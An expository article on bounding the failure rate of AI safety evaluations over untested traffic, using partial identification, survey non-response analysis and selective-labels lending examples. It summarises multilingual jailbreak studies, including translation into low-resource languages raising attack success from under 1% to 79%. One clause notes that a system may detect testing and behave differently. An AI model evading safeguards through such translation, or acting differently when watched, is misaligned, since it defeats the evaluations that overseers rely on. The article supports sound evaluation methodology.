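# Worst-case bounds on the error of AI safety evaluations for untested parts of a deployment

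## What a safety evaluation leaves untested and how large its error can be

In a safety evaluation, evaluators send an AI system requests and count how often it does something harmful or forbidden, such as explaining how to make a weapon or leaking a customer's records. The share of requests on which it does so is its *failure rate*. Developers, customers and regulators use this rate to judge a deployment, which nearly always includes kinds of requests that nobody tested. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) describes safety evaluation as an inference from test performance to behaviour under conditions outside the test. This inference requires a large enough sample, test inputs that represent the deployment, and robustness beyond the particular prompts tried.

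Survey researchers and economists have long studied how to draw conclusions when the observed cases do not represent the whole, because people refuse questionnaires and patients drop out of trials. One method is to calculate the total twice, first assuming the best possible outcomes for the unobserved cases and then the worst. The two results are called worst-case bounds, and the same arithmetic applies to an AI system that evaluators have tested on part of its work.

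### The deployment population and the part that tests reach

The *deployment population* is all the requests a system handles in use, along with the users who send them and the tools and settings involved. The *tested group* is the part whose outcomes evaluators observe, and the *untested group* is the rest. Evaluators usually try only a sample of the requests in the tested group. This introduces sampling error, which is a separate problem and shrinks as the sample grows.

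Language is the easiest gap to see. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports a joint exercise by government AI institutes, including those of Singapore, Japan, Kenya and the United Kingdom. It covered ten languages, which leaves out most of the world's languages. Safeguards tended to be slightly weaker in the other languages than in English. Protection against jailbreaks (prompts designed to talk a model out of its safeguards) was weakest, while protection of intellectual property was stronger. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), the exercise put more than 6,000 translated prompts to two open-weight models. An AI model scored the answers, and human annotators checked the scores.

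In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Gaikwad (2026) found a wider gap in a much smaller test. He sent 75 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, first in English and then in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The model gave unsafe answers to none of the 75 English requests and to 35 (9.3%) of the 375 translated ones. The requests were machine-translated, another small model labelled the answers, and no native speaker checked the translations or the labels, so the exact rate deserves little weight. Gaikwad calls the experiment an existence proof.

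Evaluations also leave some tools and long tasks untested. In a companion exercise, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), the institutes tested agents, which are models that can take actions through software. They gave each agent a simple framework and a choice of tools, and translated the benchmarks into eight languages. A company may connect the same model to other tools, give it wider permissions and leave it working for hours. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which analyses how control over AI might fail, lists tools, users, permissions, incentives and combinations of components among the things that benchmarks may omit. An evaluation built from logged requests also contains none from customers whose contracts forbid the developer to read their traffic.

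### The error of reporting the tested rate

Write u for the *untested share*, the fraction of the deployment population in the untested group. Let r_T be the failure rate in the tested group and r_U the failure rate in the untested group. Out of N requests, (1−u)·N belong to the tested group and produce (1−u)·N·r_T failures, and the other u·N produce u·N·r_U. Adding the two and dividing by N gives the overall failure rate:

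R = (1−u)·r_T + u·r_U

An evaluator who reports r_T as the rate for the whole deployment therefore makes an error of

r_T − R = u·(r_T − r_U)

The error is a product, so it is zero if there is no untested group or if the tested and untested groups fail equally often. When the untested group fails more often, the error is negative and the reported failure rate is too low. Based on Gaikwad's counts, if 30% of a deployment's requests were like his non-English ones and the rest were like his English ones, an English-only test would report a failure rate of 0%, while the overall rate would be about 2.8%.

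*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) points out that current practice implicitly treats performance on test data as an upper limit on the risk in deployment. In the notation above, this assumes that r_U is no larger than r_T. The paper's counterexample is a product where some users write mostly in toxic language. Such inputs are common in production but rare in the test, so the evaluation never properly tests the model on them. A similar gap had measured consequences in medicine, where manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, mostly on light-skinned people. As Gaikwad recounts, a later study found that the devices read dangerously low oxygen as normal nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients.

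An invented example will make it possible to compare methods. A company runs an assistant, and its evaluators can test the kinds of request that make up 70% of the traffic. The assistant fails on 2% of those. The other 30% is untested, and the company has decided that an overall failure rate above 5% is unacceptable. So r_T = 2%, u = 30%, and

R = 1.4% + 0.3·r_U

The overall rate reaches the limit when r_U is 12%, six times the tested rate. The test results don't show whether r_U is above or below 12%. Analysts who assume a multiple call the ratio of r_U to the tested rate k and try several values of it.

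### Bounds without any assumption

What the company does know about r_U is that it is a rate, and a rate lies between 0 and 1. Putting those two values into the formula for R gives the *no-assumption bounds*:

(1−u)·r_T ≤ R ≤ (1−u)·r_T + u

For the company, the lower bound is 1.4%, reached if the assistant never fails on an untested request, and the upper bound is 31.4%, reached if it always does. *Partial Identification*, a set of lecture slides by Goldsmith-Pinkham (2023), explains the same bounds with houses. A researcher who wants to know how likely houses are to sell sees results only for those put on the market. The bounds come from supposing that none of the other houses would have sold, or that all of them would have.

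These bounds are also *sharp*, meaning that no narrower pair follows from the same information. Molinari (2019), in *Econometrics with Partial Identification*, proves this for a general class of outcomes by showing that each end of the interval corresponds to a possible distribution of the missing outcomes that fits everything observed. For failures, any value of R between 1.4% and 31.4% corresponds to some r_U between 0 and 1, and the test data fit that r_U as well as any other.

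The width of the interval, the upper bound minus the lower bound, is u. It does not depend on the number of tests, so the interval would still be 30 percentage points wide whether the company ran seven hundred tests or seven million. Charles Manski, the economist who began the formal study of such bounds in 1989, explains in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) that a larger sample adds missing outcomes as well as observations. Sampling error disappears in the limit, but the ignorance about the missing part remains. The company can narrow the interval only by collecting a different kind of data, from tests on requests it has not been able to test so far.

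The table shows how the bounds move as tests reach more of the traffic, on the supposition that the tested rate stays at 2%.

| Untested share (u) | Lower bound on R | Upper bound on R |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0% | 51.0% |
| 30% | 1.4% | 31.4% |
| 10% | 1.8% | 11.8% |
| 3% | 1.94% | 4.94% |

The upper bound falls below the company's limit only when the tests reach about 97% of the traffic. A better test result would hardly help, since at u = 30% even an assistant with no failures in the tested group has an upper bound of 30%. The data alone would show that the deployment breaks the limit only if the failure rate in the tested group exceeded roughly 7.1%.

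The figure of 31.4% is the highest the overall failure rate could be if the evaluator claims no knowledge of the untested group. Using it does not require believing that the assistant fails on every untested request. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the general point that gaps in testing create uncertainty but do not prove that a hidden danger exists.

### Missing at random, and why the tested data cannot check it

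Most analysts assume something about the untested cases, usually that they are similar to the tested ones. The standard terms for such assumptions go back to the statistician Donald Rubin and distinguish three situations by what determines whether an outcome is observed.

Outcomes are *missing completely at random* if every request has the same chance of being tested, regardless of its features or outcome. This would hold if a developer picked the requests to test at random from all traffic. r_U would then equal r_T, apart from chance, and the company could report 2%.

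Outcomes are *missing at random* if tested and untested requests with the same recorded features fail at the same rate. Despite the name, the two groups may have very different mixes of features. Suppose the company's logs record whether each request is a short question or a long task. In the tested group, 90% of requests are short and fail at a rate of 1%, and 10% are long and fail at a rate of 11%, for an average of 2%. If half of the untested requests are long, the assumption implies an r_U of 6% and an overall rate of 3.2%. If the logs recorded no features, the assumption would imply that r_U equals r_T, and the estimated overall rate would be 2%.

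Outcomes are *missing not at random* if, among cases with the same recorded features, whether an outcome is observed still depends on the outcome itself. For instance, untested long tasks might fail more often than tested long tasks for a reason not recorded in the logs.

Either of the first two assumptions replaces the wide interval with a single number, but evaluators cannot tell from the test data whether the assumption holds. Suppose the company's assistant receives 1,000 requests, 700 in the tested group and 300 in the untested group, and fails on 14 of the 700. If it also fails on 6 of the 300, it has 20 failures in total and an overall failure rate of 2%. If it instead fails on 60 of the 300, it has 74 failures and a rate of 7.4%. The evaluators' records are the same in both cases, yet the company should accept the assistant in the first case and reject it in the second.

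Recording more features does not remove the problem, because one can build the same pair of worlds separately for short questions, long tasks and any finer category. Checking the estimate against held-back test data also fails, because those requests come from the tested group too. Molinari calls the assumption "non-refutable" for this reason. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, argue more generally that one can combine a single distribution of observed data with any account of the unobserved part. Infinitely many accounts therefore fit the data equally well, and more observations of the same kind cannot show which is correct. Outcomes from the untested group could, but once the company tests a random sample of those 300 requests, they are no longer untested.

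The assumption fails when the tested and untested groups differ in something nobody recorded, when the outcome itself affects whether people report it, when the untested group contains kinds of request that the tested group lacks, or when the system detects that it is being tested and behaves differently.

Statisticians say there is *overlap* when every kind of request in the untested group also occurs in the tested group. Unlike an unrecorded difference, a lack of overlap can be visible in the records. For example, some untested requests may be in Yoruba when no tested request is. The missing-at-random assumption then gives no estimate of the failure rate for Yoruba requests, because there is no tested rate to carry over.

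One solution is to use worst-case bounds only for the untested cases. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) does this when using records of an old decision rule to estimate how a new one would perform. Where the new rule takes actions that the old one never took, the method fills in the lowest and the highest possible outcomes. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (2023) does the same for rules that match reviewers with papers, where the outcomes are reviewers' ratings of their own expertise and confidence on a fixed scale.

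Suppose that a third of the company's untested requests, or 10% of all traffic, are in languages that no test includes, and that the company is willing to assume that the other untested requests, 20% of all traffic, are missing at random, with no features to adjust for. The bounds become 1.8% to 11.8%. They are much narrower than before but still too wide to settle the matter, and they now depend partly on an assumption that the company cannot check.

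### Weak assumptions and the complaint about width

*Partial identification* means reporting the range of values consistent with the data and the stated assumptions, instead of choosing assumptions strong enough to yield one estimate. Manski bases his case for it on what he calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility, that a conclusion becomes less credible as the assumptions behind it get stronger. He recommends that researchers begin with the bounds that need no assumption, then add assumptions one at a time and report what each contributes, so that readers can see how much of the final answer came from the data. Manski considers the assumption that data are missing at random rarely credible when researchers collect the data by passive observation. He sees a consensus on one exception, an ideal randomised experiment in which everyone complies with the assigned treatment and nobody drops out.

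Some assumptions are weaker than assuming that data are missing at random but still narrow the bounds considerably. In one of Manski's examples, three clinicians' records separately bound their patients' chance of survival at 0.4 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.6, and 0.5 to 1. If the chance is the same for all three sets of patients, it must lie in all three intervals, which leaves 0.5 to 0.6, a range a third as wide as the narrowest of the three. This assumption can be wrong if one clinician sees sicker patients than the others.

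Manski also argues that weak assumptions make agreement possible. A developer who trusts its private customers and a critic who distrusts them will never agree on r_U, but both must accept the interval from 1.4% to 31.4%. That narrows their dispute to whether the untested group fails more than 12% of the time.

People have long complained that these bounds are too wide. The statisticians Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey suggested a worst-case treatment of survey non-response in 1954, but Manski notes that by 1977 Cochran thought the resulting values were too large to be useful. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) describes such bounds as often uninteresting in practice. When Manski presented his early results at a conference in 1988, the econometrician Jerry Hausman objected that a client needs a point estimate and cannot use a bound. Manski gives this exchange in *The lure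 of incredible certitude* (2019) as an example of the pressure on researchers to sound certain.

Goldsmith-Pinkham considers the method powerful and asks in his slides why so few people use it. He answers with an example in which Manski and Molinari bounded the share of people infected with Covid-19 when most had never been tested. For Illinois on 24 April 2020, the bounds ran from 0.4% to 52.5%, even after they added some assumptions about who got tested. Goldsmith-Pinkham remarks that readers may see such a range as a feature or a bug, and suggests using bounds to supplement other estimates. Manski and Molinari could still conclude that infection was possibly far more common than the reported counts and that, if the death counts were accurate, the disease killed a substantially smaller share of those infected than the reported figures implied.

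The complaint is right if the bounds are used to approve a system only when the whole interval lies under 5%. A company would then have to test about 97% of its traffic, which few deployments could do. But going back to the single figure of 2% would not tell the company how the system behaves on untested traffic, because that figure depends on an assumption that World A and World B show cannot be checked. Mukundan and colleagues propose a more practical test for regulators, which is whether an action remains justified throughout the range that the evidence allows. For the invented company it does not, so the decision depends on what someone can credibly show about the untested 30%.

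### Whether open-ended use has a population to bound

All of these calculations require a definite deployment population with a definite untested share. Mukundan and colleagues doubt that this exists for open-ended conversation with language models. They argue that it is always possible to write down a probability distribution over possible inputs, but that doing so gives no reason to think future inputs will follow it. What a user types next depends on the user's choices, the model's previous answers, the interface and the task, and past conversations do not determine that process. Without a justified link between the evaluation data and future use, a benchmark average provides no guarantee about that use. This objection goes beyond doubts about whether data are missing at random, because it also calls into question u and R, and therefore the no-assumption bounds.

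The same authors allow, however, that a bounded workflow may permit a defensible distribution, and they want regulators to require explicit boundaries for the tasks, populations, languages, interfaces, tools and model versions that a claim covers. A bound can be stated for a population declared in this way. For example, the company might declare every request that one version of its assistant received through its customer-support page in September. Because this list is finite, its overall failure rate is a proportion, its untested share can be counted, and the bounds hold without any theory of how the requests arose.

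Extending the bounds to October also requires assuming that the new month's requests will resemble the old ones closely enough. The objection still largely applies here, because users learn what the assistant will do and developers change its tools. Mukundan and colleagues therefore call for monitoring changes in the environment and in how institutions use the system.

An evaluator can also make the interval look narrow by choosing which population to declare. If the company restricts its claim to the kinds of request that it tested, the untested share falls to zero and both bounds become 2%, even though the assistant still answers the other 30% of requests. Gaikwad wants every benchmark release to list the languages, jurisdictions and settings that it does and does not represent, arguing that nobody can judge whether undeclared exclusions matter. The company's figure needs the same kind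 of list, with each exclusion's share of traffic.

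## Household surveys and the range-of-bias method

Statistical agencies have long dealt with the error u·(r_T − r_U), because some households they sample refuse to take part or never answer the door. Bose (2001), in *Nonresponse Bias Analyses at the National Center for Education Statistics*, writes the bias of a survey estimate as the non-response rate multiplied by the difference between respondents and non-respondents, which is the same formula with households in place of requests. An agency can count its non-respondents but usually has no data on how their answers would have differed.

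### From response rates to assumed differences

The National Research Council's *Nonresponse Bias* (2013) explains why the response rate is a poor guide to how well a survey represents the population, though many researchers have used it as one. A low response rate makes a large error possible but does not show that there is one. In 2008, Groves and Peytcheva compiled 59 studies and found very little correlation between nonresponse rates and measured bias. In another comparison, a five-day survey using the Pew Research Center's usual methods had a response rate of 25%, and a longer, more rigorous survey reached 50%. The results were statistically indistinguishable on 77 of 84 items and differed by 4 to 8 percentage points on the other seven.

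US agencies require a separate analysis of non-response bias when too few people respond. In 2001 the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES) set the threshold at a 70% response rate, and the standard in NCES's *Nonresponse Bias Analysis* sets it at 85%. Since 2006 the Office of Management and Budget has required such an analysis for government surveys with an expected response rate below 80%.

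Most of these analyses compare respondents and non-respondents on features the agency knows for both, such as region or household size. Statisticians then sort the sample into *cells* of households with similar recorded features and use the respondents in each cell to represent its non-respondents. This removes the bias if the data are missing at random. Si, Little and colleagues (2021) note in *A Case Study of Nonresponse Bias Analysis in Educational Assessment Surveys* that most existing analyses make this assumption, partly because the alternatives depend heavily on untestable assumptions.

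Surveys of volunteering show how the assumption can fail. People who do volunteer work also answer surveys more readily, so surveys with low response rates usually contain too many volunteers. The National Research Council reports that the difference persists within demographic subgroups, so sorting people by age or sex cannot correct it.

In a *range-of-bias analysis*, statisticians calculate the estimate under several assumed differences between respondents and non-respondents in a cell, instead of assuming that the two groups are alike. The resulting range is usually much narrower than the no-assumption bounds, because the analyst chooses how large the differences may be.

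### The FoodAPS survey

Petraglia, Van de Kerckhove and Krenzke (2016), in *Review of the Potential for Nonresponse Bias in FoodAPS 2012*, applied the method to a US government survey of how households obtain food. Interviewers began with 19,237 dwellings, and 4,826 households completed the final interview. Some of the others were empty homes or households that the survey had deliberately left out after a short screening interview. The weighted response rate, which accounts for these cases, was 41.5%, so u was 58.5%.

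Response rates varied with income. Of the households listed as recipients of SNAP, the federal food-aid programme, 80% completed the screening interview, compared with 70% of the rest. Higher-income households outside SNAP were the hardest to recruit. SNAP receipt was also correlated with food insecurity, one of the survey's main outcomes, so unweighted responses would probably have overstated it. Weighting removed most of the recorded differences between respondents and the full eligible sample. People who answered the screening interview differed significantly from that sample in 25 of 106 subgroups before any adjustment and in 5 after the last non-response adjustment, about as many as chance would produce.

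This check covers only recorded features. To examine what weighting might have missed, Petraglia and colleagues divided the sample into 37 cells and assumed values for the non-respondents in each. They set the non-respondents' rate of food insecurity to 0.75, 1 or 1.25 times the respondents' rate. For spending and for the number of times a household got free food, they set the non-respondents' average to the respondents' 25th, 50th or 75th percentile.

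| Outcome | Survey estimate | Low assumption | Middle assumption | High assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Households with food insecurity | 18.92% | 16.02% | 18.84% | 21.66% |
| Spending on food at home | $105.72 | $68.86 | $112.37 | $139.76 |
| Spending on food away from home | $56.52 | $29.94 | $57.05 | $72.43 |
| Free food events | 3.02 | 1.40 | 3.32 | 4.22 |

With 58.5% of households missing, the no-assumption bounds on food insecurity would have run from roughly 8% to 66%. The multiples 0.75 and 1.25 narrow this range to less than six percentage points. Petraglia and colleagues do not derive those multiples from data, and they write that the relevance of the exercise depends on how reasonable the assumptions are. They also doubt that the 25th and 75th percentiles are realistic, because a quarter of respondents may spend, for example, $30 or less, but an entire group of non-respondents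 is unlikely to average so little.

Another weakness is that Petraglia and colleagues did not know which cells to assign to households that never completed the screening interview or refused the main study, so they spread these households evenly over all 37. The report also gives 16.0% for food insecurity in another table and does not explain the discrepancy, which is about as large as the effect of assuming a multiple of 0.75. It concludes overall that the analyses did not indicate a concern about non-response bias, although the true extent of the bias remains unknown.

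### How the calculation works

Analysts can run the same calculation with the assess_range_of_bias function in *nrba*, a package for the statistical programming language R. The function's code, in *R/range_of_bias.R*, cites the FoodAPS report as its example.

1. The analyst chooses an outcome and a variable that divides the sample into cells. Without such a variable, the function treats the whole sample as one cell. It uses only eligible respondents and eligible non-respondents, and leaves out cases whose eligibility nobody established.
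2. In each cell, the function calculates the respondents' mean. It also adds up the survey weights of the respondents and of the non-respondents. A weight is the number of households in the population that one sampled household represents.
3. The function sets the non-respondents' mean in each cell to an assumed multiple of the respondents' mean. The listed defaults are 0.5, 0.75, 0.9, 1.1, 1.25 and 1.5. For categorical outcomes it caps the result at 1, because a proportion cannot exceed 100%. For numerical outcomes the analyst can choose a percentile of the respondents' values instead.
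4. It combines the two means in each cell in proportion to their weights, and then combines the cells. This gives the mean that the full sample would have under the assumption.
5. It subtracts this full-sample mean from two estimates and reports both differences as biases. One estimate is the raw mean of the respondents. The other is the cell-adjusted estimate, which counts each cell at its full size but uses only the respondents' mean in it.

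For an AI evaluation, let t_c and u_c be the tested and untested parts of cell c as shares of all traffic, and let r_c be the tested failure rate in that cell. As long as the cap does not apply, the overall rate under an assumed multiple k is

R(k) = Σ (t_c·r_c + u_c·k·r_c)

where the sum runs over the cells. The cell-adjusted estimate is the value at k = 1, and its bias is

R(1) − R(k) = (1 − k)·Σ u_c·r_c

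The function applies the same multiple in every cell and reports no sampling error. As written, it gives an error message if the analyst omits the multiples, so anyone who wants the defaults has to type them in. Percentiles are of little use for failure rates. If each request is scored 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and 2% fail, the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles are all zero.

### The invented company, with one cell and with two

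The company in the running example has a 2% failure rate on the 70% of traffic it tests. If it treats all requests as one cell and assumes that the failure rate on the untested 30% is k times the tested rate, the overall rate is 1.4% + 0.6%·k. Values of k from 0.5 to 5 give overall rates from 1.7% to 4.4%. The overall rate reaches the company's 5% limit at k = 6, which is the *tipping point*, where the conclusion changes.

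Suppose the company also records the language of each request. Tested English requests make up 60% of all traffic and fail 1% of the time, while tested requests in other languages make up 10% and fail 8% of the time. Untested English requests make up another 10% of all traffic, and untested requests in other languages make up the remaining 20%. The tested average is still 2%, but the untested group has a larger share of requests in other languages, which failed more often in testing. The cell-adjusted estimate, which applies each language group's tested failure rate to all of its traffic, is 0.7·1% + 0.3·8% = 3.1%. With a multiple of 2 in both cells, untested English requests fail at 2% and untested requests in other languages at 16%, so the overall rate is 4.8%.

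| Assumed multiple (k) | Overall rate, one cell | Overall rate, two cells |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7% | 2.25% |
| 1 | 2.0% | 3.1% |
| 1.5 | 2.3% | 3.95% |
| 2 | 2.6% | 4.8% |
| 5 | 4.4% | 9.9% |
| 6 | 5.0% | 11.6% |

If k = 2 in both cells, the raw figure of 2% is 2.8 percentage points too low, and the cell-adjusted figure is 1.7 points too low.

With two cells, the tipping point falls from 6 to about 2.1, even though the untested group still has to fail 12% of the time for the company to reach its limit. The recorded languages now account for much of the gap between 2% and 12%, and k has to cover only the rest. Readers therefore learn very little from a tipping point unless the analyst also describes the cells.

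The split also shows that the package's default range can be too narrow. With a single cell, the default multiples of 0.5 to 1.5 give estimates from 1.7% to 2.3%. This range excludes 3.1%, the estimate obtained by assuming that tested and untested requests in the same language do not differ. The range was too narrow because the analyst had not used information in the company's logs.

The company can also vary k separately in each cell, which the package does not do. If untested English requests were the only ones worse than their tested counterparts, they would have to fail 20 times as often to raise the overall failure rate to 5%. For the other languages, failing about 2.2 times as often would be enough. Evidence about the company's untested non-English traffic is therefore much more useful than evidence about its untested English traffic.

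### Where an assumed multiple could come from

Measured differences between respondents and non-respondents are one source for the range. In a US health survey that the National Research Council cites, people who did not take part in an eye-photography component were 1.59 times as likely to report poor or fair health as respondents to the main survey. A Belgian health survey with a 61.4% response rate gave a 19% lower figure for poor health than the census, which had a 96.5% response rate. If non-response explained the whole difference and the census figure were exact, the non-respondents' rate would have been about 1.6 times the respondents'. Both multiples are outside the package's default range, and well outside the range that Petraglia and colleagues used.

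These examples show that 1.5 is not a natural upper limit, even for surveys. They provide little evidence about which multiple suits an AI system, because people in poor health skip interviews for reasons that don't apply to requests to an assistant.

Si and colleagues use a different *sensitivity parameter*, meaning a number that the analyst sets by judgement because the data cannot reveal it. Working with a US survey of kindergarten children, they first combine the recorded features into the best available prediction of each outcome, which they call a proxy. Their parameter φ runs from 0 to 1. At 0, the chance that a child's result is missing depends only on the proxy, so the data are missing at random. At 1, it depends only on the result itself. The estimated correction to the respondents' mean is proportional to

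g = (φ + (1−φ)·ρ) / (φ·ρ + (1−φ))

where ρ is the correlation between the proxy and the outcome among respondents. As φ goes from 0 to 1, g rises from ρ to 1/ρ. When ρ is 0.8, the largest correction is about 1.6 times the smallest. When ρ is 0.4, it is more than six times the smallest.

This range has an advantage over one based on fixed multiples, because it widens when the recorded features predict the outcome poorly. But the correction is also proportional to the difference between the proxy's averages in the full sample and among respondents. If those averages are equal, the correction is zero for every φ, even when respondents differ from the full sample in something nobody recorded. Si and colleagues warn that an analysis with weak predictors may find no evidence of bias when bias exists. Their model also assumes a normal distribution, which suits test scores better than rare failures.

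An analyst with no good source for k can still report the tipping point and ask whether anyone can credibly rule it out. For the invented company with two cells, ruling it out would mean arguing that untested requests fail less than about 2.1 times as often as tested requests in the same language.

### Why late responders may not resemble non-responders

Agencies sometimes try to learn about non-respondents from the people who were hardest to recruit. Bose describes a study of postsecondary students that grouped respondents by interview date. Later respondents were more likely to have attended institutions with programmes shorter than four years, and less likely to be enrolled in spring 1998. If the trend continued, non-respondents would differ from early respondents even more than late respondents did.

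Petraglia and colleagues used a similar check for FoodAPS. They plotted the running average of each outcome against the number of times interviewers had tried to reach a household for the screening interview. The averages varied more before the sixth attempt but changed little overall, which they took as a sign that non-response had caused no serious problem.

Late respondents may differ from people who never respond. Someone who works long hours and finally answers on the eighth attempt may resemble other people who are seldom home, but there is much less reason to expect them to resemble someone who answers on the first attempt and refuses to take part. Suppose that 18% of early respondents, 19% of late respondents and 30% of people who refuse are food insecure. The trend among respondents would look almost flat, but the survey estimate would still be far too low. NCES cautions that late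 respondents may not resemble nonrespondents, and that comparing early and late respondents may be less effective when response rates are low or the collection period is short.

In FoodAPS, households in the poorest and least educated areas were more likely to complete the screening interview and agree to take part, but then more likely to drop out before finishing. The reasons for non-response evidently changed between stages. The number of attempts needed to complete the screening interview measures how hard a household was to reach at the start, but about four in ten of the households selected for the main study were lost after that interview.

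An AI developer would face the same difficulty if it added test languages one at a time and used the latest additions to represent those still untested. It would probably start with languages that have available translators and graders. A language that stays untested because nobody can grade the answers may differ from all the tested ones. A follow-up test on a random sample of the untested requests would avoid this guesswork, if the developer can run one.

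### Measured differences between languages

Language is a useful place to look for evidence about k, because researchers have run the same safety tests in several languages. The older studies found large differences between languages. Yong, Menghini and Bach tested GPT-4 in 2023. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), they found that translating unsafe English prompts into low-resource languages (those with little training data) raised the rate at which the prompts got past the model's safeguards from under 1% to 79%. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a literature review, puts the corresponding rate for high-resource languages (those with plenty of training data) below 15%. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* also cites Deng and colleagues, who found in 2024 that models gave harmful answers roughly three times as often in low-resource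 languages as in high-resource ones.

Recent differences are often much smaller. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) compares the safety scores of 14 models on 670 English prompts with their scores on 2,680 prompts in four languages, including English. Subtracting each score from 1 gives an approximate failure rate, and removing the English quarter from the total gives a rate for the other three languages. That rate ranges from about 0.9 times the English rate for DeepSeek V3.2 to about 1.5 times for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The ratio can't be calculated for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 because both had perfect scores to two decimal places.

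These ratios fall within the package's default range, but a company whose assistant fails 2% of the time should be careful about using them, because a system that rarely fails in English could have a much larger ratio. Mistral Large failed on about 80% of the English prompts, so its ratio could not have exceeded 1.25 even if it had failed on every non-English prompt. Several of the other models failed on 35% to 55% of the English prompts, which limits their ratios to maximums of about 1.8 to 2.9, depending on the model.

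Larger ratios also appear in recent work. Gaikwad cites a 2025 study by Singhania and colleagues that reports up to 195% more safety failures in multi-turn non-English conversations than in single-turn English ones. That is a ratio of up to 2.95, although the longer conversations may explain part of it. Gaikwad's own test produced no English failures, so the ratio can't be calculated. In his non-English results, the model gave unsafe answers to 4.4% of standard requests and 19.2% of requests with additional context. A company that sorted its traffic only by language would miss such a difference.

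Other studies found that English can be the less safe language. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) found 22 model configurations that were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) found that English had the lowest harmful response rates on single requests but the highest average rate in longer, machine-translated conversations, at 73% compared with 46% to 69% for four African languages. Marx and Dunaiski suspect that poor translation made some of those languages look safer than they were.

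A low measured rate may thus reflect a model's inability to follow the request. *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026), which tests models that take both images and text, raises the same possibility for Norwegian. Attacks succeeded least often in Norwegian and English. Better safety training likely explains the low rate in English, but weaker ability to follow instructions may explain it in Norwegian. If a developer later improves the model's Norwegian, the multiple it had measured could rise without a change in safety training.

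An average can also hide which requests fail. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026), in *IndicSafe*, tested models in 12 South Asian languages and found only 12.8% agreement between languages in the safety judgments on identical prompts. A model may have similar failure rates in two languages but fail on different requests in each. If the untested traffic contains more of the requests that fail in one language, a multiple based on the average will be misleading.

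The table applies some of these ratios to the company, assuming for simplicity that it has tested only English requests and that all of its untested requests are in other languages.

| Source of the ratio | Multiple | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| *AIR-BENCH Live*, lowest | 0.9 | 1.9% |
| *AIR-BENCH Live*, highest | 1.5 | 2.3% |
| Singhania and colleagues, highest | 2.95 | 3.2% |
| Deng and colleagues | about 3 | 3.2% |
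| Yong, Menghini and Bach | more than 79 | 31.4% |

In the last row the cap applies, because 79 times 2% is more than 100%. The calculation then returns the no-assumption upper bound.

In the two-cell version, the company needs k to be the ratio between untested and tested requests in the same language, which these studies did not measure. Their ratios compare English with other languages, a difference the two cells already account for, so none of them can be used directly as k. A model that predicts failures in a new language could supply some of the missing evidence. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* reports that its statistical model still predicted well when the researchers withheld an entire language, with an AUC of 0.875, compared with 0.940 when they did not. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen non-failure.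 A model can rank requests well and still predict the wrong failure rate, so a company would have to check the predicted rate before deriving k from it.

### Whether AI safety evaluations report such ranges

A limited search of research papers found no AI safety evaluation that reports its overall failure rate under several assumed multiples. The search did not cover system cards, the documents that developers publish about their models, which may contain an example.

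*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026), the nearest work, bounds the chance of encountering a kind of failure that testers have not yet seen, and updates the bound as they draw more samples. In a simulation with rare unseen failures, the bound held in about 96% of runs after 10,000 samples, close to the intended 95%. This helps a tester decide when to stop sampling, but it does not limit how much worse a company's assistant might be on traffic that the company never samples.

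## Loan applications where only approved borrowers' outcomes are seen

A bank learns whether a person repays a loan only if it grants the loan, yet it needs a risk score that works for everyone who applies. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem, because past decisions determine which cases have a label (a recorded outcome). Judges have the same problem, since they see whether defendants skip court only if they release them. The bank's own decisions create much of the gap in its data, whereas survey data has gaps because some people choose not to answer.

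In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls meeting this problem when he advised a company that wanted software to decide on small loans. He could check the software's predictions against repayment records when it refused someone the loan officers had approved, but not when it approved someone they had refused, because no loan had been made. The width of the no-assumption bounds on the comparison between the software and the officers is therefore proportional to the share of applicants whom the officers refused and the software would approve. If the software is stricter than the officers in nearly every case, that share is close to zero, even if the officers refused most applicants.

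The lender Monedo measured the gap directly by approving 1,967 applications for small loans in Spain at random, including some it would normally refuse (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, *Fighting Sampling Bias*, 2024). Of these loans, 66% went bad, meaning that the borrower fell behind for at least three months in a row, compared with 39% of the loans Monedo approved in the usual way. If Monedo normally accepted between 20% and 40% of applicants, the range the paper gives for its past policies, then about 73% to 84% of loans to the people it refused would have gone bad, roughly twice the rate among those it accepted. Few lenders run such experiments because, as *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) points out, doing so means lending to high-risk people they would normally turn away.

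A lender has an advantage over a survey agency because it may know exactly why outcomes are missing. They are missing at random if the lender decides only from recorded features, for instance by always following the same score, and missing not at random if staff overrule the score because of a court judgment that the data do not include. But a lender that strictly follows a score approves everyone on one side of a cut-off and nobody on the other, which leaves no overlap between approved and rejected applicants. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) describes the same difficulty with human experts, who may agree so firmly on some cases that those cases almost never get a label.

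### Limits on the difference between similar applicants

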